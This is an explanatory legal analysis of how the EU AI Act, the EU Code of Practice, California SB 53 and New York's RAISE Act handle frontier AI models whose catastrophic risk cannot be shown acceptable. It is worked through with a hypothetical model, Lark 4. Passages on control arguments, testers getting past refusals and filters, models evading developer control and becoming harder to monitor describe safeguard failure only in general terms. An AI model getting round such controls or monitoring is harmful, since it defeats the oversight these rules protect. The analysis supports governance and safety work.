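# Legal consequences when a frontier AI developer cannot demonstrate acceptable risk

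## What does it mean that a developer cannot show acceptable risk?

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Their developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test new models before release to see whether they could help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance by giving competent advice on biological weapons. A few new laws govern this work: the European Union's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Older, more general law also applies, especially the rules on court orders and compensation for harm.

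Testing may show that a model's risk is acceptable, show that it is unacceptable, or leave an evidence gap, in which the developer cannot show that the risk is acceptable and no one else can show that it is unacceptable. Suppose people would tolerate a yearly probability of catastrophe of at most one in 100,000. A model's risk is acceptable if every defensible estimate is below that limit, and unacceptable if every one is above it. In an evidence gap, some defensible estimates are below the limit and others are above it. The model may then be harmless or very dangerous, and nobody can tell which. None of the three laws sets such a limit as a number.

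### Safety cases and inability arguments

A developer who wants to show acceptable risk can write a safety case, a form of argument that AI researchers adopted from older industries. *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* describes it as a structured, evidence-based argument for why the risk of a safety-critical system is acceptable. A safety case always concerns a specific use and setting, so a case for a model that ten vetted laboratories use does not cover the same model on the open internet. The developer divides one main claim into narrower claims until test results or documents can support each of them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) sketches a case for a widely deployed model. The main claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk, and it is supported by several capability "red lines", each with evidence that the model has not crossed it. Buhl and colleagues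 explicitly did not claim that such a case would be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems.

That sketch rests on an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because tests show it lacks the capability to cause the harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sets out the standard form. A red team, a group of experts who play the attacker, lists the ways in which users or the AI itself could cause an unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted the model. The team then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that cannot do them cannot carry out those plans either. The developer trains the model further on these tasks, for example with human demonstrations, and checks that it still fails. The argument also assumes that this extra training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has, that the model will not acquire the ability later while in use, and that the red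 team is about as good at finding dangerous strategies as real attackers would be. Where all of this holds, the conclusion is strong because it does not depend on safeguards, and the model would be too weak to be dangerous even if the developer published it with every restriction removed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, calls this the implicit argument behind any use of capability tests to show safety.

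If a model fails the proxy tasks, its developer can argue that it cannot do the harm. If the model passes, the developer loses that argument, but the pass does not show that the model can do the harm, because answering hard questions about a virus is a small part of making and releasing one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies a second premise on which safety cases often rely, that evaluators will see precursors of a dangerous capability before the capability itself arrives. Even if evaluators get that warning, it does not establish how dangerous the model is.

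Anthropic has reported this situation in its own models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the third version of its safety framework (its written rules for assessing severe risks and deciding whether to proceed), describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. The models pass most of the quick, easy-to-run tests, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these tests alone are not strong evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic supported an extensive wet-lab trial (a study of practical laboratory work), but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic has reason to resist a finding of high risk, but it gave up its claim of low risk even though it had as much reason to keep making it.

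A developer that cannot show its system is incapable of serious harm needs a different argument for safety. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a control argument, in which the developer concedes that the system could cause serious harm but claims that restrictions prevent it. The argument also requires assurance that nobody will steal the model's weights (its numerical parameters) or modify the system to remove the restrictions. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* also reports this shift to control arguments, along with a prediction by the researcher Buck Shlegeris that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". A control argument depends on the restrictions, so it is weaker if testers get past them.

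A developer that cannot make a safety case may not hold the model back. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* disputes the assumption, which its author attributes to some people in AI safety, that companies will make rigorous cases for existentially dangerous systems and would act very differently if they could not. This is one author's forecast, but if it is right, any restraint has to come from something other than the safety case, and law is an obvious candidate.

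### An invented example

Larkfield, a hypothetical company with annual revenue above $500 million, has used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a new model, Lark 4, and wants to release it in the EU, California and New York. Larkfield's earlier models failed its biology tests, so the company could rely on an inability argument. Lark 4 passes those tests. Larkfield has trained it to refuse requests for help with biological weapons and has added filters, but testers sometimes get past both. Nobody has shown that the answers they obtain would enable an attack that would otherwise have failed. Larkfield has no defensible estimate of the remaining risk.

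The expected number of additional catastrophes a year is roughly *n* × *s* × *u*, where *n* is the number of people a year who would seriously try to use Lark 4 for a biological attack, *s* is the share of them who get past the safeguards, and *u* is the added probability, for each person who gets past, that the model's help leads to a catastrophe. Larkfield has some idea of *s* from the testers' work; suppose it is one in ten. For *n*, anything from 1 to 100 might be defensible, and for *u*, anything from one in 100,000 to one in 100. The product then ranges from one in a million to one in ten. More testing of the safeguards would improve the estimate of *s* but barely narrow this range, which comes from the uncertainty about *n* and *u*.

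### Systemic risk and catastrophic risk

The European and American laws use different terms for the danger they address, and the AI Act's term is systemic risk. Point 65 on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the Act's definitions, limits it to risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of either the models' reach or "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the products and services that others build on the model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard changes as those models advance. The definition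 contains no casualty or damage figure.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act use the term catastrophic risk, and they do give figures. The enacted Californian text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an online archive of AI laws, defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two results. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, and a fall in the value of shares does not count. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

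- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from the model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

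New York's definition, in the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, matches California's in substance and uses the same figures. The match is deliberate and came from Senate Bill S8828, which rewrote the earlier version of the Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The danger from Lark 4 fits the European definition fairly easily, since harm to public health is a reasonably foreseeable effect of help with biological weapons. The American definition is harder to apply. Larkfield could argue that Lark 4 repeats what textbooks already contain, or that its help falls short of expert level. The risk must also be "material", and nobody can be sure that it is if nobody can estimate it. Both statutes reduce the difficulty by requiring large developers to describe how they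 assess whether a model has capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk. A developer can hardly avoid that task by pointing to its own uncertainty. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion measure only the severity of the harm, and Larkfield cannot establish its probability.

### Four kinds of legal duty

The legal effect of an evidence gap depends on what the law requires of the developer. If the law requires a safe outcome, Larkfield may not release a model whose risk is in fact unacceptable. Nobody can tell whether Lark 4's risk is unacceptable, so the result would depend on who has to prove it. If the law requires a process, such as assessing risks and reviewing safeguards before release, Larkfield can comply by taking every step even if the gap remains, unless the process itself requires it to stop. If the law requires disclosure, Larkfield can comply by reporting the gap truthfully,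 but it risks a violation if it conceals the gap or claims more confidence than its tests support. A duty to pay for harm becomes relevant only after someone has been harmed. A court must then decide whether it was careless to release Lark 4 without knowing its risk (negligence), or it can order compensation without proof of carelessness (strict liability).

### The burden of proof

The burden of proof determines who loses if a fact cannot be established. In civil cases it normally lies with the party who makes the claim. In most American civil cases, that party must show that the claim is more likely true than false, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence. The burden has little effect when the evidence is clear, but it can decide the whole case when the evidence is inconclusive. For example, if the evidence cannot establish whether Lark 4's risk is acceptable, a rule that requires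 Larkfield to show acceptable risk before release would keep the model off the market. On the same evidence, Larkfield could release the model under a rule that lets an authority stop the release only by showing unacceptable risk.

Legislators can shift the burden of proof, and SB 53 does so for whistleblowers. An employee who sues over retaliation for a protected report must first show, by a preponderance of the evidence, that conduct the law forbids contributed to the alleged retaliation. The developer must then show, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way for legitimate and independent reasons. If the evidence on this point is evenly balanced, the developer loses. AGORA's text of SB 53 contains no comparable clause on whether a model's risk is acceptable.

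A presumption is a milder device. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Lark 4's training used well over that amount. The Commission only has to establish the amount of computation, and the provider (the Act's word for the developer that places a model on the EU market) then has to argue against the classification. The presumption determines which rules apply to the model, but it does not determine whether the model's risk is acceptable.

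### The three laws in December 2026

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply (Eduverse, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, drawing on the official text). The power to fine these providers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Only the Commission can enforce the chapter, through its AI Office (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and about reports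 that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). If those reports are accurate, gaps in the evidence will become harder to close.

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Both American laws impose some duties on every frontier developer, but the other duties and the main civil penalties apply only to large developers.

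| Law | Who must comply | In force since | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (rules on systemic risk) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk; presumption of high-impact capabilities above 10²⁵ training operations | 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations; further duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | 1 January 2026 | California Attorney General |
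| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same thresholds as California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Not yet in force; starts 1 January 2027 | New York Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services administers the Act and can penalise missing or false filings |

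## What does the EU AI Act itself require?

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. These duties apply even if nobody has shown that a model is dangerous. The text supports two readings of how far a provider must reduce a risk that it cannot measure.

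### Which models carry the duties

Under Article 51, systemic-risk duties apply to a model with high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of computation among the criteria for designation. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Q&A from March 2025, adds capability evaluations, the number of users and access to tools. These criteria measure a model's capability and reach but not the probability that it will cause a catastrophe.

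The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition in Article 51, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so this deadline can fall before training ends. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider can contest the classification in the same notification, but it must present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risks. If the provider cannot demonstrate this, the Commission must reject the arguments.

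Article 52 therefore puts the burden of proof on the provider, whose challenge to the classification fails if the evidence is insufficient. Larkfield could not contest the classification of Lark 4 with any confidence. Even for a weaker model, an inability argument about biology would not have been enough, because the provider must also rule out the other systemic risks. Larkfield may still release Lark 4 despite the classification, subject to the duties in Article 55.

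Contesting the classification does not suspend those duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duties end only when the provider learns that the Commission has accepted its arguments. If the Commission rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. A provider whose model the Commission has designated must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons.

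A company that modifies someone else's model rarely takes on these duties. The European Commission considers the company a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. Someone could train Lark 4 to stop refusing dangerous requests with far less computation, so Larkfield has to consider such modifications in its own risk assessment.

### The four duties in Article 55(1)

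Point (a) requires the provider to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. Larkfield must therefore record the cases where testers got past Lark 4's safeguards. The European Commission's *Recital 114* page calls for evaluations "in particular prior to" the model's first placing on the market and allows internal or independent external testing, as appropriate. Larkfield can comply with point (a) even if the results are inconclusive, if its methods are good enough.

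Point (b) matters most for the evidence gap. It requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", where those risks may come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it. Because the duty covers possible risks, Larkfield cannot avoid it by pointing out that nobody has proved Lark 4 dangerous.

Under Recital 114, providers should assess and mitigate these risks continuously, for example through risk-management policies, monitoring after release, cooperation along the value chain and "appropriate measures along the entire model's lifecycle". Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes. Recital 114 does not define "appropriate", but its examples make clear that the work starts before release and continues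 after it. For Lark 4, monitoring could reveal how many users seriously seek help with biological weapons, which Larkfield can only guess before release. If monitoring showed more attempts than expected, Larkfield would have to reassess the risk and might have to restrict access.

Much of this would be impossible if Larkfield published the model's weights, because it could not monitor every user or withdraw every copy. The European Commission accepts that measures may be harder to implement after an open release, and concludes that providers may need to assess and mitigate systemic risks before release.

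Under point (c), the provider must track and document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. Inconclusive test results are not an incident, so this point does not by itself require Larkfield to report such results.

Point (d) requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Recital 115* page covers leaks, unauthorised releases, theft of the model and the circumvention of safety measures. The protection should suit the circumstances and "the risks involved", but Larkfield does not know how large those risks are. If it relies on a control argument, it needs strong protection whatever their size, because that argument depends on nobody stealing the weights.

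### What the Article leaves out

Article 55 does not set an acceptable level of risk, require providers to obtain approval before release, or prohibit release when a risk is unmitigated. Other parts of the AI Act are stricter. For example, certain high-risk AI systems must pass an assessment by an independent body before they reach the market.

A closer comparison is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. It also bans systems for which such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, if the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to the accompanying recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or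 sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output.

A similar clause on biological weapons would probably have kept Lark 4 off the market until Larkfield could show that its safeguards worked well enough. The comparison is limited because legislators wrote the ban two years after Article 55 and for a problem that is much easier to observe. But when they revised the Act in 2026, they did not add a release condition to Article 55.

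### A duty of effort or a duty of result?

Article 55(1)(b) could be read as a duty to make a serious effort. A provider would then comply if it investigated the risks properly and took the measures a serious provider would take, even if the remaining risk was unknown. The article could also be read as a duty to achieve a result, in which case a provider whose measures failed would be in breach however hard it had tried.

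The wording of the Article gives some support to the effort reading. The provider must *ensure* an *adequate* level of cybersecurity protection, which describes a result. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risk, but the Article sets no level that it has to reach. Recital 115 also gives the effort reading some support. It states that if a model causes a serious incident "despite efforts to identify and prevent risks", the provider should track and report the incident. This wording would be odd if every serious incident proved a breach of the duty to mitigate.

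Supporters of the result reading can rely on the word "mitigate", since a company that installs a useless filter has not mitigated a risk, even if it tried to. They can also cite the European Commission's statement that providers who do not use the Code of Practice should adopt measures that are "adequate, effective, and proportionate". Whether a measure is effective depends on its results, although "proportionate" suggests a limit to what the Commission can demand.

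Signatories of the Code also commit to proceed only if they determine that the systemic risks are acceptable, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). This commitment is weak evidence of what Article 55 requires. The Code is meant to show how providers can comply with the Article, but it is voluntary and may go further than the Act.

The European Commission's general guidance does not settle the matter. In its FAQ, the Commission writes that providers must "take steps to ensure the model's safety and security", which fits both readings. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in July 2025 that providers must ensure that the models are "safe and secure", which sounds like a duty of result. But CSET did not argue for that reading, and it called the Act "relatively vague" in the same article on how providers should implement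 the requirements. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The result reading can mean two things, and the difference matters for Lark 4. Suppose Larkfield improves its filters until one would-be attacker in 1,000 gets past them, instead of one in ten. The lowest defensible estimate of additional catastrophes a year then falls from one in a million to one in 100 million, and the highest falls from one in ten to one in 1,000. Every defensible estimate is now 100 times lower, so Larkfield can show that it has reduced the risk even though it doesn't know how large the risk is. If the required result is a real reduction, Larkfield has achieved it.

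If the Act requires providers to achieve an acceptable level of risk, the evidence gap remains. Some estimates would still be far above a limit of one in 100,000. To bring the highest estimate down to that limit, Larkfield would have to ensure that no more than one would-be attacker in 100,000 gets past the filters. The Act sets no limit, so it is hard to see how a provider could know what it had to achieve. The text fits better with a duty to make a serious effort, including measures that actually reduce the risk.

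The burden of proof complicates the choice between the readings. Article 52 makes the provider demonstrate the absence of systemic risk, but Article 55(1) has no equivalent rule. If the Commission has to prove a breach, it could hardly enforce a duty to reach an acceptable level of risk while the evidence gap lasts. The effort reading may be easier to enforce during that time, even though it looks more lenient, because the Commission could more easily show that Larkfield skipped an obvious test or ignored a known weakness in its filters.

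### Three ways to demonstrate compliance

Article 55(2) lets a provider rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body draws up at the Commission's request. Under the presumption of conformity, authorities presume that a provider following such a standard complies with the duties the standard covers.

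A code has less legal force. The recitals of the Omnibus state that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", and the European Commission had taken the same position in March 2025, so CSET was wrong to say that the Code of Practice offers one. Signing does have advantages. The AI Office may take a provider's adherence into account when it monitors compliance, and the Commission may count the provider's commitments in its favour when it sets a fine. The AI Office also promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, but only for the first year, which ended on 2 August 2026, too early to help with Lark 4.

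A provider that uses neither a code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance. The European Commission expects the provider to explain why its means are adequate, and then assesses the explanation. If Larkfield takes this route, it has to justify its methods, such as its choice of tests and its response to the successful attacks on its filters, although Article 55(1) does not expressly require this. Justifying its methods is still easier than showing that Lark 4's risk is acceptable, unless the Commission treats methods as inadequate solely because they leave the risk unknown. The wording of Article 55(2) does not rule this out.

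### Models already on the market

The Digital Omnibus kept the August 2027 deadline in Article 111(3) for general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. It amended other parts of Article 111 and postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

The Omnibus also left the duties in Article 55 unchanged. Within Articles 51 to 56, it replaced only Article 56(6), on the approval of codes. The Commission can no longer give a code general validity across the EU through an implementing act, a binding measure that puts a law into effect. Instead, it assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes its conclusion.

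Under the transition rule, two models with the same evidence gap can have different compliance deadlines. Suppose Larkfield released an earlier model, Lark 3, in the EU in June 2025, and better testing now suggests that it too might help with biological weapons. Larkfield has until August 2027 to bring Lark 3 into line with Article 55, but Lark 4 must comply from the start.

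## What does the EU Code of Practice add?

The Code of Practice bars companies that have signed it from releasing a model whose risk is unknown, which Article 55 does not do. Signatories commit to release a model only after they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, so a lack of evidence counts against release. However, each signatory writes and applies its own criteria for that decision.

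The Code dates from 10 July 2025 and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the safety and security chapter matters only to providers of models with systemic risk. The chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, consists of ten commitments divided into more detailed "measures". Suppose Larkfield has signed this chapter and now wants to release Lark 4.

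### Identifying and estimating the risks

Commitment 1 requires a safety framework containing the company's criteria for acceptable risk, the safeguards it would need at each level of risk, and estimates of when its models will reach the next level. Larkfield must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about Lark 4, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office must receive an unredacted copy within five business days, so it would have Larkfield's criteria about a week before the model is released.

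Under Commitment 2, Larkfield identifies the systemic risks. Every signatory must examine four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

It must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm. In one scenario for Lark 4, a small group with some laboratory training gets past the filters and obtains help with a biological weapon.

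Commitment 3 covers the analysis. Larkfield gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as past incidents and expert opinion. It then tests Lark 4, works out how the harm in each scenario could happen, and estimates its probability and severity. The testers must be at least as skilled as the attackers in the scenario at bringing out the model's abilities, and they need adequate access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most tests. Larkfield must also test its safeguards under attack, and the tests must be more thorough the more its decision depends on those safeguards. For Lark 4, the decision depends on them almost entirely, because the inability argument has failed.

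*How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary by Henry Papadatos in AI Frontiers, calls the duty to estimate risk a major advance. Companies had typically compared test results with capability thresholds without estimating the risk itself. But the Code also accepts qualitative estimates, such as "moderate" or "critical". Without better estimation methods, Larkfield might therefore write "moderate" for a risk that could be anywhere between one in a million and one in ten.

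### Risk tiers and the safety margin

Measure 4.1 requires Larkfield to set risk tiers for each of the four listed risks. A tier is a measurable level of risk, defined by what a model can do and, optionally, by other measures such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than the one the model has reached. For example, Larkfield could put models that fail its biology tests in tier 1 and models that pass them, such as Lark 4, in tier 2. Tier 3 would be for models that, in a controlled trial, make novices much better at the relevant laboratory work.

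The framework must also explain how Larkfield uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why this method ensures that each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. Suppose Larkfield treats a tier 2 model as acceptable if every defensible estimate of its risk, with safeguards in place, is at most one additional catastrophe per 100,000 years.

Larkfield must then add a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin must allow for capability gains after the assessment and for weak elicitation, where testers fail to bring out everything the model can do. It must also allow for safeguards that people circumvent, disable or subvert. The Code does not set the margin's size or a method for calculating it.

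Larkfield could reason that weak elicitation may have hidden half of the help that Lark 4 can give, that new tools may double that help again, and that real attackers may get past the filters twice as often as the testers did. Together, these would make the true risk 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times the estimate. A tenfold margin covers this and lowers Larkfield's working limit from one in 100,000 to one in a million.

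The Code's recitals also mention the precautionary principle, which allows action against a serious risk before the science is complete. They cite it only as a reason for signatories to take current trends into account when identifying risks. The safety margin therefore matters more than the principle for Lark 4, because it makes the test stricter as uncertainty grows.

### The decision to proceed

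Under Measure 4.2, signatories will proceed with the development, release or use of a model only if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable". Otherwise, they must take appropriate measures before they proceed. They must withhold the model, restrict access to it, or withdraw or recall it, as necessary. They must also add safeguards, identify and analyse the risks again, and decide again whether they are acceptable. The same applies if a signatory can reasonably foresee that it will soon be unable to determine that the risks are acceptable.

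These measures apply when risks are "not determined to be acceptable". This covers risks that Larkfield has found to be unacceptable and risks on which it could not reach a conclusion. Larkfield therefore has the burden of showing that Lark 4's risks are acceptable, and nobody else has to show that the model is dangerous. At first, however, Larkfield itself judges whether it has met that burden.

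The table applies Larkfield's rule to three release plans. As before, *n* is the number of serious would-be attackers a year, *s* is the share who get past the safeguards, and *u* is the added probability of catastrophe for each one who does. The value of *u* still ranges from one in 100,000 to one in 100.

| Release plan | *n* | *s* | Lowest estimate per year | Highest estimate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
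| Public, current filters | 1 to 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 |
| Public, better filters | 1 to 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Vetted laboratories, better filters | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1 million |

Both public releases fail because their highest estimates are far above one in a million. For the third plan, Larkfield assumes that vetting makes it defensible to expect at most one serious attempt in ten years. The plan's highest estimate just meets the working limit, so Larkfield may release Lark 4 to these laboratories if the other systemic risks are also acceptable. Larkfield still doesn't know how much Lark 4 would help an attacker, but it has reduced the other two factors enough that this uncertainty doesn't change the decision.

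### What the developer still decides

If Larkfield's framework instead treated a tier 2 model as acceptable whenever its filters stop at least eight in ten attackers, Larkfield could release Lark 4 to the public at once, because the model's current filters stop about nine in ten. The risk might still be as high as one catastrophe in ten years.

Larkfield would then have to justify the rule by explaining why stopping eight in ten attackers ensures an acceptable risk when it does not know how many attackers there are or how much the model would help them. A convincing explanation is hard to imagine, but the Code does not require anyone to accept it before Larkfield releases the model.

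As CSET points out, providers choose their own level of acceptable risk but must set it in advance. Signatories can still update their frameworks, so CSET is only partly right to conclude that providers cannot adjust the level flexibly before a release. If Lark 4 failed the stricter rule, Larkfield could try to replace it with the looser one. It would have to record how and why it changed the rule, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. This makes a convenient change easier to detect but does not rule it out.

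The AI Office has begun to limit this discretion. Some frameworks contain marginal-risk clauses, which let a developer accept more risk from its own model because others already offer comparable models. The office discussed these clauses on 17 July 2026 with the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that it chairs. It took the position that they may apply only in exceptional circumstances and under strict requirements for evidence and procedure, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026). On this view, Larkfield could not justify a public release simply by pointing to a rival's equally risky model.

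### The Model Report

Under Measure 7.2, the Model Report must contain a detailed justification of why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margin. It must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and describe how the company decided to proceed. For the release to vetted laboratories, Larkfield would explain the estimates in the last row of the table. The justification would no longer hold, for example, if attackers got past the filters more often than Larkfield had assumed, or if someone stole a laboratory's login details.

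The report must also include all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can therefore check Larkfield's conclusion against some of the evidence behind it.

Measure 7.7 requires Larkfield to give the AI Office the report by the time it places the model on the market, but nobody has to approve the report first. Larkfield may submit it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and Larkfield provides an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain Larkfield's justification for proceeding, but the detailed test results can wait for the full report.

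The AI Office has said it will work closely with signatories so that models can reach the EU market "without delay", according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. This suggests that the Code is not a licensing system.

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Examples are a serious incident, a near miss, a change in the model's capabilities or use, and better test methods. Suppose that six months after release, a new technique gets one in 50 attackers past Lark 4's filters. The highest estimate rises 20-fold to one in 50,000, which exceeds Larkfield's limit even without the margin. Larkfield must repeat the full assessment. If it can't bring the estimate back down, it must restrict access further or withdraw the model under Measure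 4.2.

Larkfield has "a reasonable amount of time" to complete the update, and the Code does not automatically suspend the release while the company reassesses the model. But if Larkfield deliberately changes Lark 4, such as by giving it new tools, it must finish the assessment before the change reaches the market. A signatory must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

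### Similarly safe or safer models

The Code reduces some duties for a model that is about as safe as, or safer than, an existing "safe reference model". The new model must not create a materially different risk scenario. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. No known differences or other reasonable grounds may point to a materially higher risk. A model that meets these conditions for one risk does not need outside evaluators for that risk. If it meets them for every risk, it does not need the six-monthly updates either.

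Lark 4 does not qualify for this exemption for biological risk, because it passes tests that Larkfield's earlier models failed. A smaller version might later qualify with Lark 4 as its reference. But offering that version to the public would probably create a different risk scenario, because Lark 4's assessment covered only use by vetted laboratories.

The exemption can also let a company benefit from a gap in evidence. A reference model must normally have completed the full assessment. However, a model on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 qualifies without it if the company knows enough about the model's characteristics and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable.

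Lark 3, for example, reached the market just before that date. Larkfield could argue that the later test results on biological weapons only create doubt and give no reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is unacceptable. Lark 3 could then still serve as a reference for similar models. The Code requires a wide safety margin for comparing a similar model with the reference model and for missing information about the reference model, but it does not expressly require one for judging whether the reference model's own risk is acceptable.

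If Lark 3 lost its status as a reference, Larkfield would have six months to find another one or complete the steps it had skipped.

### When no outside evaluator is available

Unless the exemption applies, the company must have the model tested by independent outside evaluators as well as by its own staff. The outside evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience with model evaluations and suitable information security. A company that cannot find qualified evaluators may proceed without them if it started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and explain in the Model Report why this exception applied.

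If nobody qualified responds to Larkfield's call and the company widens its safety margin from 10 to 20, its working limit falls to one in two million. Even the release to vetted laboratories is then unacceptable until Larkfield reduces the risk further. The Code does not specify how much a company should widen its margin to account for the extra uncertainty, so another company might barely change its own.

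The AI Office's first formal requests for information covered independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026).

### Who signed and who did not

In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Probably fewer than 21 have to apply the safety and security chapter, because some of the companies may not have a model with systemic risk.

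xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Outlook Business (2025) reported that xAI announced this choice on 31 July 2025 and considered the rules in the other chapters harmful.

Meta refused to sign and is not on the Commission's list. It still refused after the Commission clarified that companies could opt out of individual chapters, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice*. In July 2026, Meta signed a separate EU code on AI-generated content, as PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026) reported, but that code does not cover systemic risk. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

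A company that has not signed the Code has to justify its own measures to the AI Office. The European Commission suggests doing this with a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. It also warns that companies that have not signed may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. If Larkfield had not signed, a gap analysis would show whether it had any equivalent of Measure 4.2. Larkfield could argue that Article 55 does not require an equivalent, but it would have to make that argument to the AI Office, which enforces the Act.

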